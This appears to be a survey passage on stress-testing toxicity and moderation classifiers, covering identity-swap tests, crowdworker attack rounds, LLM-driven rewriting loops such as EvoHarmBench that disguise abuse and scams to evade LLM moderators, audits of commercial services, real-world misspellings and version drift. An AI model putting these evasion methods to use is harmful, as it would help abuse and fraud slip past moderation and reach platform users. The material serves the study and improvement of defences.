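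Every group appeared in the same sentences, so the results also serve as an identity-swap test of each system. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, but the same sentences about "woke people" averaged only 0.417. Perspective's averages for the two groups were much closer, at 0.588 and 0.508. The gap in OpenAI's scores may reflect its policy rather than an error, since religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" is not. Such a gap would be harder to justify in a classifier meant to detect any kind of abuse.

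It is also unclear which scores for the positive sentences are errors. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false alarms, but many people would consider praise for the Klan hateful, and by that standard OpenAI's service erred. Perspective's average of 0.596 for positive sentences about "stupid people" is also hard to judge, because the group's name is itself an insult.

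The language models gave both a score and a verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed depended on the group. For Mistral Large it was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians, around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for sentences containing slurs against Black people. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was effectively zero for some slurs, so the model called almost every sentence containing them hateful, whatever the score. Newer models have replaced these versions, so the exact figures are out of date, but they show that a language model can apply different standards to its score and its verdict, and that an identity swap can flip the verdict even when the score stays the same.

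## People and language models as testers

Automated searches and matched sentences both rely on edits chosen in advance, such as a list of synonyms or a set of identity terms. A person trying to get an insult past a filter instead guesses which part of a blocked message triggered the filter and writes a new one. The new message may share no words with the old one. It might turn the insult into a metaphor or a backhanded compliment, which no synonym list would produce.

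Extra attempts, like extra paraphrases, help even a tester who learns nothing from the results, but a tester who learns from each result will do better. Researchers have hired people to test this way, and more recently have used language models.

### Build it, break it, fix it

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) made the task into a game for crowdworkers, who wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped a classifier would mark as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could earn five points per round, with two tries at each point, and they saw the classifier's result after each try.

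The original classifier was a BERT model trained on Wikipedia comments. In each of three rounds, the team collected 1,000 messages that had gone undetected and used most of them to retrain the model. From round 2 onwards, a message had to get past both the original and the newest version. The table shows the workers' results.

| Round | Average points out of 5 | Messages the original model missed | Messages the newest model missed |
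|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | – |
| 2 | 2.56 | 75.8% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 19.1% |

Both models judged the same messages, so the comparison within each row is fair. By round 3, the workers got 83% of their messages past the original classifier but only 19% past a version trained on two earlier rounds of attacks.

The workers' points give little sign that seeing the verdict on a first try improved the second. In round 3, 18.3% of messages fooled both models. At that rate, two independent tries would earn 1.7 points out of 5, close to the actual 1.6, and the same calculation fits rounds 1 and 2. It may hide some learning, because workers needed a second try mainly when they were struggling.

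To see how the game changed what people wrote, the team asked other workers for 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat. In samples of 100 messages from each group, 13% of these ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with none of the round 1 messages written to fool the classifier. The messages written to fool it more often used figurative language (19% versus 11%) and negation (23% versus 12%). One worker fooled the classifier with a phrase about "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

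These failures differ from the flips in earlier experiments because the workers wrote their messages from scratch, so there is usually no close variant that the classifier scored correctly. The messages show kinds of abuse that the classifier can't recognise, but not how sensitive its score is to small wording changes.

The labels are also less certain than those in the matched tests. The worker who wrote each offensive message also labeled it. Dinan and colleagues found these messages clearly offensive, but they describe a two-person review only for the safe messages. The safe messages came from an existing collection of friendly chats, so a model could score well partly by learning the style of those chats.

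On test messages from all three rounds, the final model reached an F1 score of 67.6. The original model scored 0 because the team had kept only messages that model missed. A model trained on the 3,000 ordinary offensive messages is a fairer comparison, and it scored 41.8. Training on the attacks therefore helped the classifier more than training on the same number of ordinary offensive messages.

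But this also lowered the F1 score on the Wikipedia comments from 83.4 to 78.0. The share of flagged comments that were false alarms nearly doubled, from 15% to 29%.

In the last round, the workers saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply. They found this easier, and their average rose to 2.89 points, even though they faced the best classifier so far. The reply "reading the menu doesn't count" is insulting only because the other person has just said they love to read. Models given the conversation reached an F1 score of 66.4 on such replies, compared with 59.0 for models without it.

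### Four rounds of hate speech on Dynabench

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a larger version with 20 trained annotators. *Dynatask* (2022) lists this work among the hate speech projects on Dynabench, a web platform where people write examples to try to fool a live model over several rounds. *Dynabench* (2021) argued that how often people can fool a model measures progress better than the model's score on a fixed test.

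The annotators wrote 41,255 entries, of which 54% were hateful. The rest were harmless, though many were meant to trigger false alarms. In round 1, the annotators could try any approach against RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which the team had trained on 468,928 texts from existing datasets. In round 2, they worked from a list of weaknesses that earlier research had found. For rounds 3 and 4, they looked for ideas on real hateful websites and substantially altered what they found. In round 4, each annotator also focused on one target group.

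From round 2 onward, half of the entries were matched perturbations. An annotator changed an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its correct label, for example by replacing the group under attack with "the local council". Like the HateCheck pairs with different labels, these pairs expose a model that relies on shortcuts.

The labels went through more checks than in 2019. In round 1, a second annotator checked every entry, experts reviewed the 1,011 disputed ones, and the team dropped 385. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the model, one person checked each perturbation, and experts settled between 760 and 981 cases per round. Agreement on the original entries fell from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (on the same scale as kappa) in round 2 to 0.55 and 0.52 in the last two rounds. The annotators had moved towards subtle, realistic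 hate, and reasonable people differ more over such texts.

The next table shows how often each round's entries fooled that round's model. The last column gives each model's macro F1 on one fixed test made of entries from round 4. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Round | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged | All entries misjudged | Macro F1 on the round 4 test |
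|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 76.0 |

(The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures for rounds 1 and 4. The order here follows its table, which is the one that fits the number of entries.)

The overall error rate halved, but the rounds are not comparable. The annotators became more skilled, which raises the rate, though they wrote the perturbations without seeing the model's predictions, which probably lowers it from round 2 onwards. Such an error rate depends on the testers as well as the model, which makes it a flawed measure of progress.

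The fixed round 4 test is more informative. Retraining on round 1 raised the model's score on other round 1 entries from 44.8 to 90.2 but did not improve its score on the fixed test, so it had learned little beyond the tricks it had seen. Its score on that test rose substantially only after it trained on round 2. A model trained on round 2 alone scored 74.9, while one trained on round 1 alone scored 52.4. Round 2 introduced both the perturbations and the list of known weaknesses, and Vidgen and colleagues did not separate their effects.

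The annotators' writing habits also affected the data. Some reused templates and changed only the name of the group, partly because this let them exploit the same weakness repeatedly. The team banned this. When the team left all entries by certain annotators out of training and tested the model on them, its performance dropped substantially, so the model had partly learned how particular people write. About half the entries in the final test sets come from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

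On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Perspective scored 77% at the time and was right on only 48% of the harmless cases. HateCheck was not an independent check, though, because it tests for much the same weaknesses as those on the round 2 list. The second model did worse than the first on HateCheck's harmless cases, so fooling a model and retraining it once can increase false alarms, as it did for Dinan and colleagues.

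Later projects used the method on other material. *Hatemoji* (2021) describes adversarial examples of hate expressed with emoji. Models trained on these examples became substantially better at detecting such hate and still performed strongly on plain text. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) reports four rounds in German, with 10,996 examples. Annotators received suggested texts to check or build on, which made them faster and their examples more effective. Training on the examples improved models by 18 to 20 percentage points on the project's own test and on HateCheck.

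### Whether people find what programs miss

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared people with search programs at replacing words in texts to fool a model that judged sentiment. People did about as well as the programs and were much more efficient, but their edits preserved the original sentiment less well. Human testers' edits therefore need checking, as programs' edits do.

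People's main advantage as testers seems to be the kind of failure they find. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), training a classifier on machine-made attacks did not necessarily protect it against human ones. Training on a generative model's imitations of human attacks raised accuracy on a hate speech test by 8% compared with training on the real human attacks alone. The experiments also showed that attack methods with higher success rates were not always more useful for defending the classifier. A method can succeed often by exploiting the same weakness repeatedly.

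### Scoring a tester on novelty

Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, accounted for this concern in how they measured success. They used online comments that people had labelled with five types of toxicity: identity attack, insult, obscenity, threat and sexually explicit content. In each test, they held out one type and gave the tester 25 toxic comments of other types to start from. A new comment counted as a full success only if it passed Perspective and belonged to the held-out type.

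The testing methods ranged from simple word edits to rewrites by PaLM 2, Google's large language model, with its safety filters switched off. In "rewrite", the team asked PaLM 2 to make a comment harder to detect without making it less toxic. In "self-refine", the model first explained why the comment was toxic. In "discover-adapt", it first named a kind of toxicity, such as misogyny, and then steered the comment towards it. Polyjuice, an older tool, uses GPT-2, a small language model, to vary a sentence. The results for identity attacks are below.

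| Method | Passed Perspective | Judged to be an identity attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word edits | 2.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Synonyms from a thesaurus | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| CLARE | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Rewrite | 48.2% | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-refine | 57.2% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Discover-adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

Language models got far more comments past Perspective than the word edits did. Some automated searches have near-perfect success rates, but they use the classifier's score to choose their edits, while the random and thesaurus edits here were made without it. PaLM 2's rewrites apparently didn't use the score either, and relied on the model's own prediction of what a detector would miss.

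The paper's summary says that the best method succeeded on unseen types of harm only 5% of the time. That figure is right for identity attacks (5.0%) and threats (5.4%), but the best results for the other three types ranged from 2.0% to 3.6%. The 5.4% came from Polyjuice rather than PaLM 2. All these rates are rough because they come from repeated samples of 50 comments, and 5% of 50 is two or three comments.

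The joint rate is low largely because it requires two uncommon outcomes at once. If passing Perspective and changing type were independent, discover-adapt would do both 5.6% of the time on identity attacks (0.216 × 0.260), close to the observed 5.0%. For obscenity, the same calculation gives 5.7%, but the observed rate was 1.2%. This shortfall makes sense because Perspective catches obscene words most easily.

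The novelty score also has problems. PaLM 2 classified the comments by type, and on a balanced test it was right about identity attacks 84% of the time. If it errs equally in both directions, it will find an identity attack in 16% of comments that contain none, which is a higher rate than most methods in the table scored. Swapping synonyms should rarely create a new type of abuse, yet PaLM 2 found the held-out type in 10% to 34% of the thesaurus method's comments, depending on which type was held out. Some of the starting comments may also have contained the held-out type without being labeled for it. And "unseen" means only that the type was missing from the 25 starting comments. Perspective's training data very likely included all five types, so the experiment measures the tester's inventiveness, not the classifier's performance on a new form of abuse.

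Some of the rewrites counted as successes were also probably no longer toxic. Lal and colleagues assumed that each rewrite kept its toxic label, but one of Polyjuice's operations is negation, which can reverse a comment's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, PaLM 2 removed the swear word from a complaint and left "This is insane, lock up Maryland instead!", which many people would not consider toxic.

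*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports the same softening in adversarial texts that several language models worked together to write and check. The rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive than the originals when the researchers read them, so someone has to check that the abuse is still there. The researchers suggest that the models avoided slang because it triggers detectors so strongly. Detoxify, for example, gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence advising people not to call anyone a "b****".

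### EvoHarmBench: twelve rounds of rewriting

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) made that check part of the search. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, started with 5,002 Chinese posts that moderation had missed on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and users had later reported. A language model picked out posts whose writers seemed to be disguising their meaning. Two professional moderators then labelled each post independently, and a third checked the result. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users to other sites.

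The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar content. For each cluster, a language model rewrote all the posts using a single written strategy. The moderator under test then blocked or passed each rewrite and gave a reason. Another model compared each rewrite with its original and rated from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survived. A model then used this feedback to propose a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher on the same posts. The loop ran for 12 rounds.

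A cluster's score is the average of b × c over its posts. Here b is 1 if the rewrite passes moderation and 0 if not, and c converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1:

c = (rating − 1) / 4

The attack success rate is the share of posts whose rewrite passes with c of at least 0.5, which means a rating of 3 or more. Suppose a cluster has four posts. Three rewrites pass, with ratings of 5, 3 and 2, and the moderator blocks the fourth. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.44, and the success rate is 50%. A rewrite that passes only because it has become harmless or unreadable adds nothing to either measure.

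The main test covered seven leading language models, each with a written policy for the relevant category. The table compares their miss rates on the original posts with the success rates after 12 rounds.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites, all categories | Successful rewrites, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
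| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The models had already missed 38.4% of the posts before any rewriting, so the average success rate of 80.3% is not a flip rate. Even if every one of those misses counted as a success after rewriting, the remaining successes would amount to 68% of the posts the models had caught, so the loop reversed most of the correct verdicts. Success rose steeply in the early rounds and then levelled off.

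Only the abuse column is relevant to toxicity in the narrow sense, since gambling adverts and spam may break a platform's rules without insulting anyone. Abuse was the hardest category to get past all seven models, perhaps because an insult has to stay recognisable to hurt, while an advert only has to convey a contact address. Even so, the average miss rate of 62.5% is high. Jian and colleagues give no separate miss rate for the original abusive posts, so it is unclear how much of the 62.5% is due to the rewriting.

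The strategies also set no limit on how many words change, so a rewrite can recast a post completely. The benchmark therefore shows that the models can fail to detect a thoroughly disguised meaning, which is a different weakness from a score that flips after a small wording change.

The judgment that a rewrite keeps its meaning depends on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that rates it. The model sees the original next to the rewrite, which a reader on a forum would not. The standard is also fairly low, since a rating of 3 in the advertising guidelines covers contact details that a reader can recover only with substantial reasoning.

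People checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They found that the harm remained in 84% of those the model had rated 3 or higher, and in 77% of those it had rated lower. Because the model missed so many harmful rewrites, Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound. That is doubtful for the seven leading models. If 84% of the successes are real, the success rate falls from 80% to about 67% of all posts. To bring it back up to 80%, nearly all of the remaining posts would have to be rewrites that passed moderation with a low rating, and some were surely blocked.

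The success rate depends heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp running the loop, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result is weak evidence about Gemini, because GPT-5.5 refused the request, returned a warning or wrote a harmless text in 79.5% of cases. About 60% of the rewrites it did attempt succeeded. The comparison with Qwen is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed all the models in the loop together, including the one that rates the rewrites. A stricter rater would lower the success rate even if the rewrites were just as good.

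Unlike an ordinary user, the tester in this loop reads the moderator's reasons for each decision and can try a strategy on a whole cluster of posts without anyone suspending its account. The researchers also measured each strategy's success on the same posts they had used to improve it, so it might do worse on new posts of the same kind.

A transfer test gives a better idea of how well the rewrites work without that feedback. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites aimed at one of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and submitted them to another. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. The three models had missed 31.7% to 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting added roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, about half as much as with direct feedback.

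The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure how many of them a moderator would wrongly block in achieving a lower success rate. A moderator that blocked everything would score 0%, the best possible result. In their policies, the researchers told the models to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, which protects ordinary users but makes disguised posts easier to miss. The same policies applied before and after the posts were rewritten, so they don't explain why the success rate rose. However, a stricter policy might well have lowered both success rates while flagging more innocent posts.

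## Audits of deployed moderation services

The tester in EvoHarmBench could read a moderator's reasons for each decision, but an outside auditor of a commercial moderation service usually sees only a few numbers for each text. Auditors use these numbers to find out how services that websites already use treat different groups and ways of writing, whether or not anyone is trying to fool the services.

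### What an outsider can see

When an auditor submits a text, the service returns a score for each of its categories, such as insult or threat. The documentation may add a version number or a date. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared the documentation of five services as part of a 2024 audit. Google and OpenAI dated the model behind their service, while Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not. Jigsaw was more open in other ways, discussing where Perspective's training data came from, publishing performance figures and advising customers on thresholds. But outsiders could not inspect the weights or full training data of any of the five.

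Undisclosed details of a moderation service can mislead an auditor. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An auditor who edited a word beyond that point would see no change in the score and might wrongly conclude that the classifier was stable.

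They also point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic. A score of 0.8 may therefore not mean that eight in ten readers would object, as the documentation suggested. Suppose 0.8 is the probability that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are, which makes the odds 4 to 1. On a forum where only one comment in ten is toxic, the odds become

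4 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44,

or a probability of about 31%. An auditor who doesn't know how the provider scaled the scores can still compare two versions of a sentence, but has little basis for choosing a threshold.

### Six simple edits in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested six automatic edits on seven research models for detecting hate speech, then tried a combination on Perspective. Two of the edits changed words, by swapping two letters near the middle or replacing letters with similar-looking digits. Two changed the spacing, by adding a space inside words or removing every space. The last two added 10 to 50 unrelated words to the end of the message, either common English words or common words from the harmless part of the model's training data.

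Two of the models take short strings of characters as input, and five take whole words. The table gives their average F1 scores for hateful texts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Two character models | Five word models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Letters swapped | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Letters replaced by digits | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| All spaces removed | 0.55 | 0.00 |
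| Common words added | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Harmless training words added | 0.48 | 0.25 |

A word-based model treats any word outside its vocabulary as "unknown", so a single typo can hide an insult from it. Removing the spaces turns the entire comment into one unknown word. One of the models had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text.

A character model loses much less evidence to a typo. The models in this test read strings of one to five characters. "Idiot" contains 14 different strings of that length, and 10 of them also occur in "idiiot".

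Both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word models on tweets, so the training data may explain part of the gap. But the pattern across edits also fits an explanation based on how the models read text. Adding spaces had no effect on the character models, while adding unrelated words, which leaves every original word intact, hurt both kinds. Today's classifiers mostly read fragments of words, so they fall somewhere between the two.

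Adding words can also distort a toxicity score. A classifier that weighs all the words together may give an insult a low score when a harmless sentence follows it, even though the insult is unchanged. The opposite error occurred when adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82.

Retraining the models on edited texts restored much of their performance, but the word-based models still failed when the spaces were missing. To test Perspective, Gröndahl and colleagues reused the nine sentences from the 2017 test. Removing the spaces and adding one friendly word lowered the scores from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37.

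### Five services in 2024

The 2018 study tested only a handful of sentences on a commercial service. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. They ran three experiments between March and August 2024, so the results describe the services as they were then.

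The first experiment measured errors on four existing datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain mostly contain explicit abuse. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which conveys contempt through stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language rather than obvious slurs. ToxiGen's texts are largely machine-written. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts that it missed.

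| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / about 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The 54% miss rate for OpenAI corrects the paper's figure of 33.2%, which doesn't fit its other results. On a set that is half hateful, missing 33.2% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagging 5.6% of the others would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% matches the reported accuracy. The other four services' figures for ToxiGen are consistent.

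All five services missed more hate in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts but wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless ones, so its threshold was probably too high for this material. It scored a randomly chosen hateful text from the set above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate, with some additional false alarms.

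A different threshold would have helped Google's service less, because it ranked texts poorly. Given a hateful text and a harmless one, it scored the hateful one higher only 52% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also flagged more harmless texts than any other service in every dataset. In one part of ToxiGen, with 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

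Perspective's results also show why a provider's own figures need checking. Jigsaw reported ranking accuracy of 97% to 99% on its test data. The audit measured 97% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets.

### How much the services relied on group names

The team ran a second experiment to test whether a change of wording would change the verdict, which error rates on unrelated sentences can't show. In a version of the identity-swap test that Garg and colleagues had proposed, they replaced 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones. They then compared the scores across 25,738 pairs made from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 made from HateXplain.

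Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores at all five services. "Gay" had a mean effect of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, though this effect disappeared in hateful sentences. Terms for Latino people often lowered the scores. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

These are average differences in score, not flip rates. They were generally larger in harmless sentences, probably because the other words in a hateful sentence had already pushed its score close to 1, where a wording change has less effect.

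The HateXplain pairs are weaker evidence than the templates. One pair changes a complaint about "Muslim immigration" to one about "Christian immigration". This removes the stereotype, so readers might well judge the two versions differently.

The paper's statement that 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral identity terms "were labeled as hate speech" is easy to misread. The figure is the share that the dataset's annotators labelled hateful, not the share that the services flagged. The breakdown by group confirms this, since the shares that annotators labelled hateful average 85% when weighted by the number of sentences in each group. Almost half of the sentences contain terms for Muslims, and 97% of those were labelled hateful. For the other groups combined, the share is about 75%.

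The 85% therefore doesn't measure the services' errors, but a classifier trained on data this one-sided could learn the kind of shortcut that Dixon and colleagues found.

The third experiment used a method called SHAP to look for the words responsible for the errors. SHAP hides different combinations of words and divides the change in score among the words. Each word's share is the average change in score when that word is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the words.

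Suppose a two-word text scores 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only the first visible, 0.2 with only the second visible, and 0.8 with both visible. The first word adds 0.4 if it is revealed before the second and 0.6 if it is revealed after, so its share is the average, 0.5. The second word adds 0.1 if it is revealed before the first and 0.3 if after, so its share is 0.2. The two shares add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

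The number of word combinations SHAP can test grows very quickly with the length of the text, so the team applied it only to misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. This still took more than a million queries. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 terms that contributed most to false alarms on ToxiGen were names of groups. Words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass undetected.

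The analysis left out texts that the services had judged correctly, so it can't show whether group names mattered more in the errors than in the correct judgments. The identity swaps are better evidence on this question because they changed only the group named in each sentence.

Two of the researchers also read 928 of the false alarms and 1,086 of the misses and sorted them by likely cause. The next table gives some of the causes as a percentage of each service's errors. The first three columns cover false alarms and the last three cover misses.

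| Service | Neutral mention of a group | Counter-speech | Reclaimed slur | Implicit hate | Unusual name for a group | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 9% | 6% | 23% | 15% | 0% |
| Google | 18% | 9% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 7% | 4% | 28% | 9% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 6% | 10% | 19% | 12% | 2% |
| Perspective | 6% | 9% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 2% |

These percentages depend on what the datasets contain. Counter-speech made up 9% of Perspective's false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the counter-speech Perspective flagged. If the datasets contained little counter-speech, Perspective could have flagged nearly all of it and still produced the same figure. A service with no errors involving reclaimed slurs may have handled them well, or may have been tested on very few.

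The researchers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels. They judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless, depending on the service. They were unsure about many others. The services' true error rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, but bad labels did not explain most of the errors the researchers read.

The audit covered only English. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic, and it cites earlier work in which rearranging the words of a sentence changed the score but not the meaning. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite another test, in which an abusive word scored 0.97 in English and its Hindi equivalent scored 0.10. On a site with users in several languages, translating a comment can therefore change its verdict as much as misspelling a word.

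### Misspellings that people actually write

Altered spelling explained at most 3% of the misses in the 2024 audit. But most of the benchmark texts were not attempts to get past a filter, so the figure is weak evidence about people who do try. Automated searches imitate such people but often produce misspellings that nobody would write.

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 real spelling variants from over 18 million sentences, mostly from social media, news comments and Wikipedia. Its program, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike. It builds on Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, which keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also recognises lookalike symbols and can require more of the opening letters to match. It then discards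 words that differ from the original by too many characters.

The team then checked whether people use the misspellings that different programs produce. They searched Reddit for variants of five offensive words, counting only variants that at least 50 people had used. They also searched 34 million news comments for variants of more than 3,000 offensive words.

| Program | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
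|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because it had collected its variants from similar sites. The Reddit figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug also come from only 31 variants each. Even so, most misspellings from the three rule-based programs never appeared in the news comments, so their success rates measure what someone could achieve with the software rather than what moderators usually see.

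Real misspellings were also harder to clean up. The researchers attacked two models on three tasks, using software to remove accents, replace lookalike symbols and correct spelling before the models read the text. DeepWordBug succeeded on at most 4% of texts in any test and VIPER on at most 18%, while TextBugger averaged 66% and ANTHRO 74%. Spelling correctors rely on fixed lists of common errors and limit how far a word can be from its correction, but people can repeat a letter as often as they like.

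The effect on Perspective depended on whether anyone chose the misspellings deliberately. Perspective caught 95% of 200 toxic comments in their original form. It caught 90% when the researchers randomly altered a quarter of each comment using real misspellings, and 82% when they altered half. But when a program searched through both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's misspellings for the most damaging ones, Perspective caught only 12%. (The paper calls these figures precision, but all 200 comments were toxic, so they must be the share caught.)

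*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) turned ANTHRO's collection into a test set that people had checked. A program found the word in each comment that most affected a toxicity model's prediction and replaced it with a misspelling that someone had used online. Crowdworkers then compared the two versions and approved 1,339 of the 1,707 pairs with usable answers. A real misspelling can therefore look wrong when a program puts it into someone else's sentence. One reason is that ANTHRO sometimes confuses separate words that sound alike, such as "maim" and "mam".

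Four spelling correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words in this set. They handled unusual capitals well, but three restored only 29% to 54% of words with repeated letters, and the fourth restored 70%.

People sometimes alter spellings for emphasis rather than to avoid a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a tool that keeps collecting new variants from Reddit and Twitter, gives the example "democRATs". This spelling adds an insult to a neutral word, so a higher toxicity score may be right. A test that assumes that no human misspelling changes the correct label would count the higher score as an error.

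### When the service changes and the sentence does not

A provider can replace the model behind a service at any time, and the same text may then get a different score, which is called version drift. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe how Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting customers stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it could not announce all of them even there.

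The 2017 examples show the effect because researchers retested some of them in 2018 and 2022. Ye and colleagues ran the 2022 test but didn't report new scores for the unaltered sentences.

| Sentence | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate comment with "idiot" | 0.84 | 0.95 | – |
| Same comment with "idiiot" | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Political comment with "moron" | 0.80 | 0.96 | – |
| Same comment with a dot inside "moron" | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

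By 2018, neither edit lowered the score below 0.5, but for different reasons. Doubling the letter in "idiot" lowered the logit by only 0.2, compared with 3.0 in 2017, so the model had become much better at handling that misspelling. The dot inside "moron" still lowered the logit by 2.6, compared with 3.3 before. That comment stayed above 0.5 mainly because the unaltered version now scored much higher.

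Whether an update has fixed an edge case also depends on the threshold. In 2018, eight of the nine altered sentences from the original test scored above 0.5, but only three scored above 0.8, the default threshold in Talk, so a site using that default would still have missed the other six.

Updates can also reduce score differences between groups. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective scored "I am a man" at 0.20 and "I am a woman" at 0.42 in August 2017, and describes the service as greatly improved three years later. These retests found no repaired flip that had returned, but one could return whenever a provider retrains a model for another purpose. Customers would not know unless they kept testing the old examples.

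Drift can also create apparent flips. If a tester scores the original sentence in March and the edited one in June, the difference combines two effects:

observed change = effect of the edit + effect of any update

Scoring both versions at the same time almost always removes the second effect. Repeating the whole test later shows whether the result still holds. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran their first two experiments in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results. This is good evidence that the services changed little in those months, but it doesn't show how they behave in 2026.

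Updates to a scoring model can affect toxicity results on a large dataset more than many wording changes do. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recount that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in 2023 with a newer version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text was unchanged.

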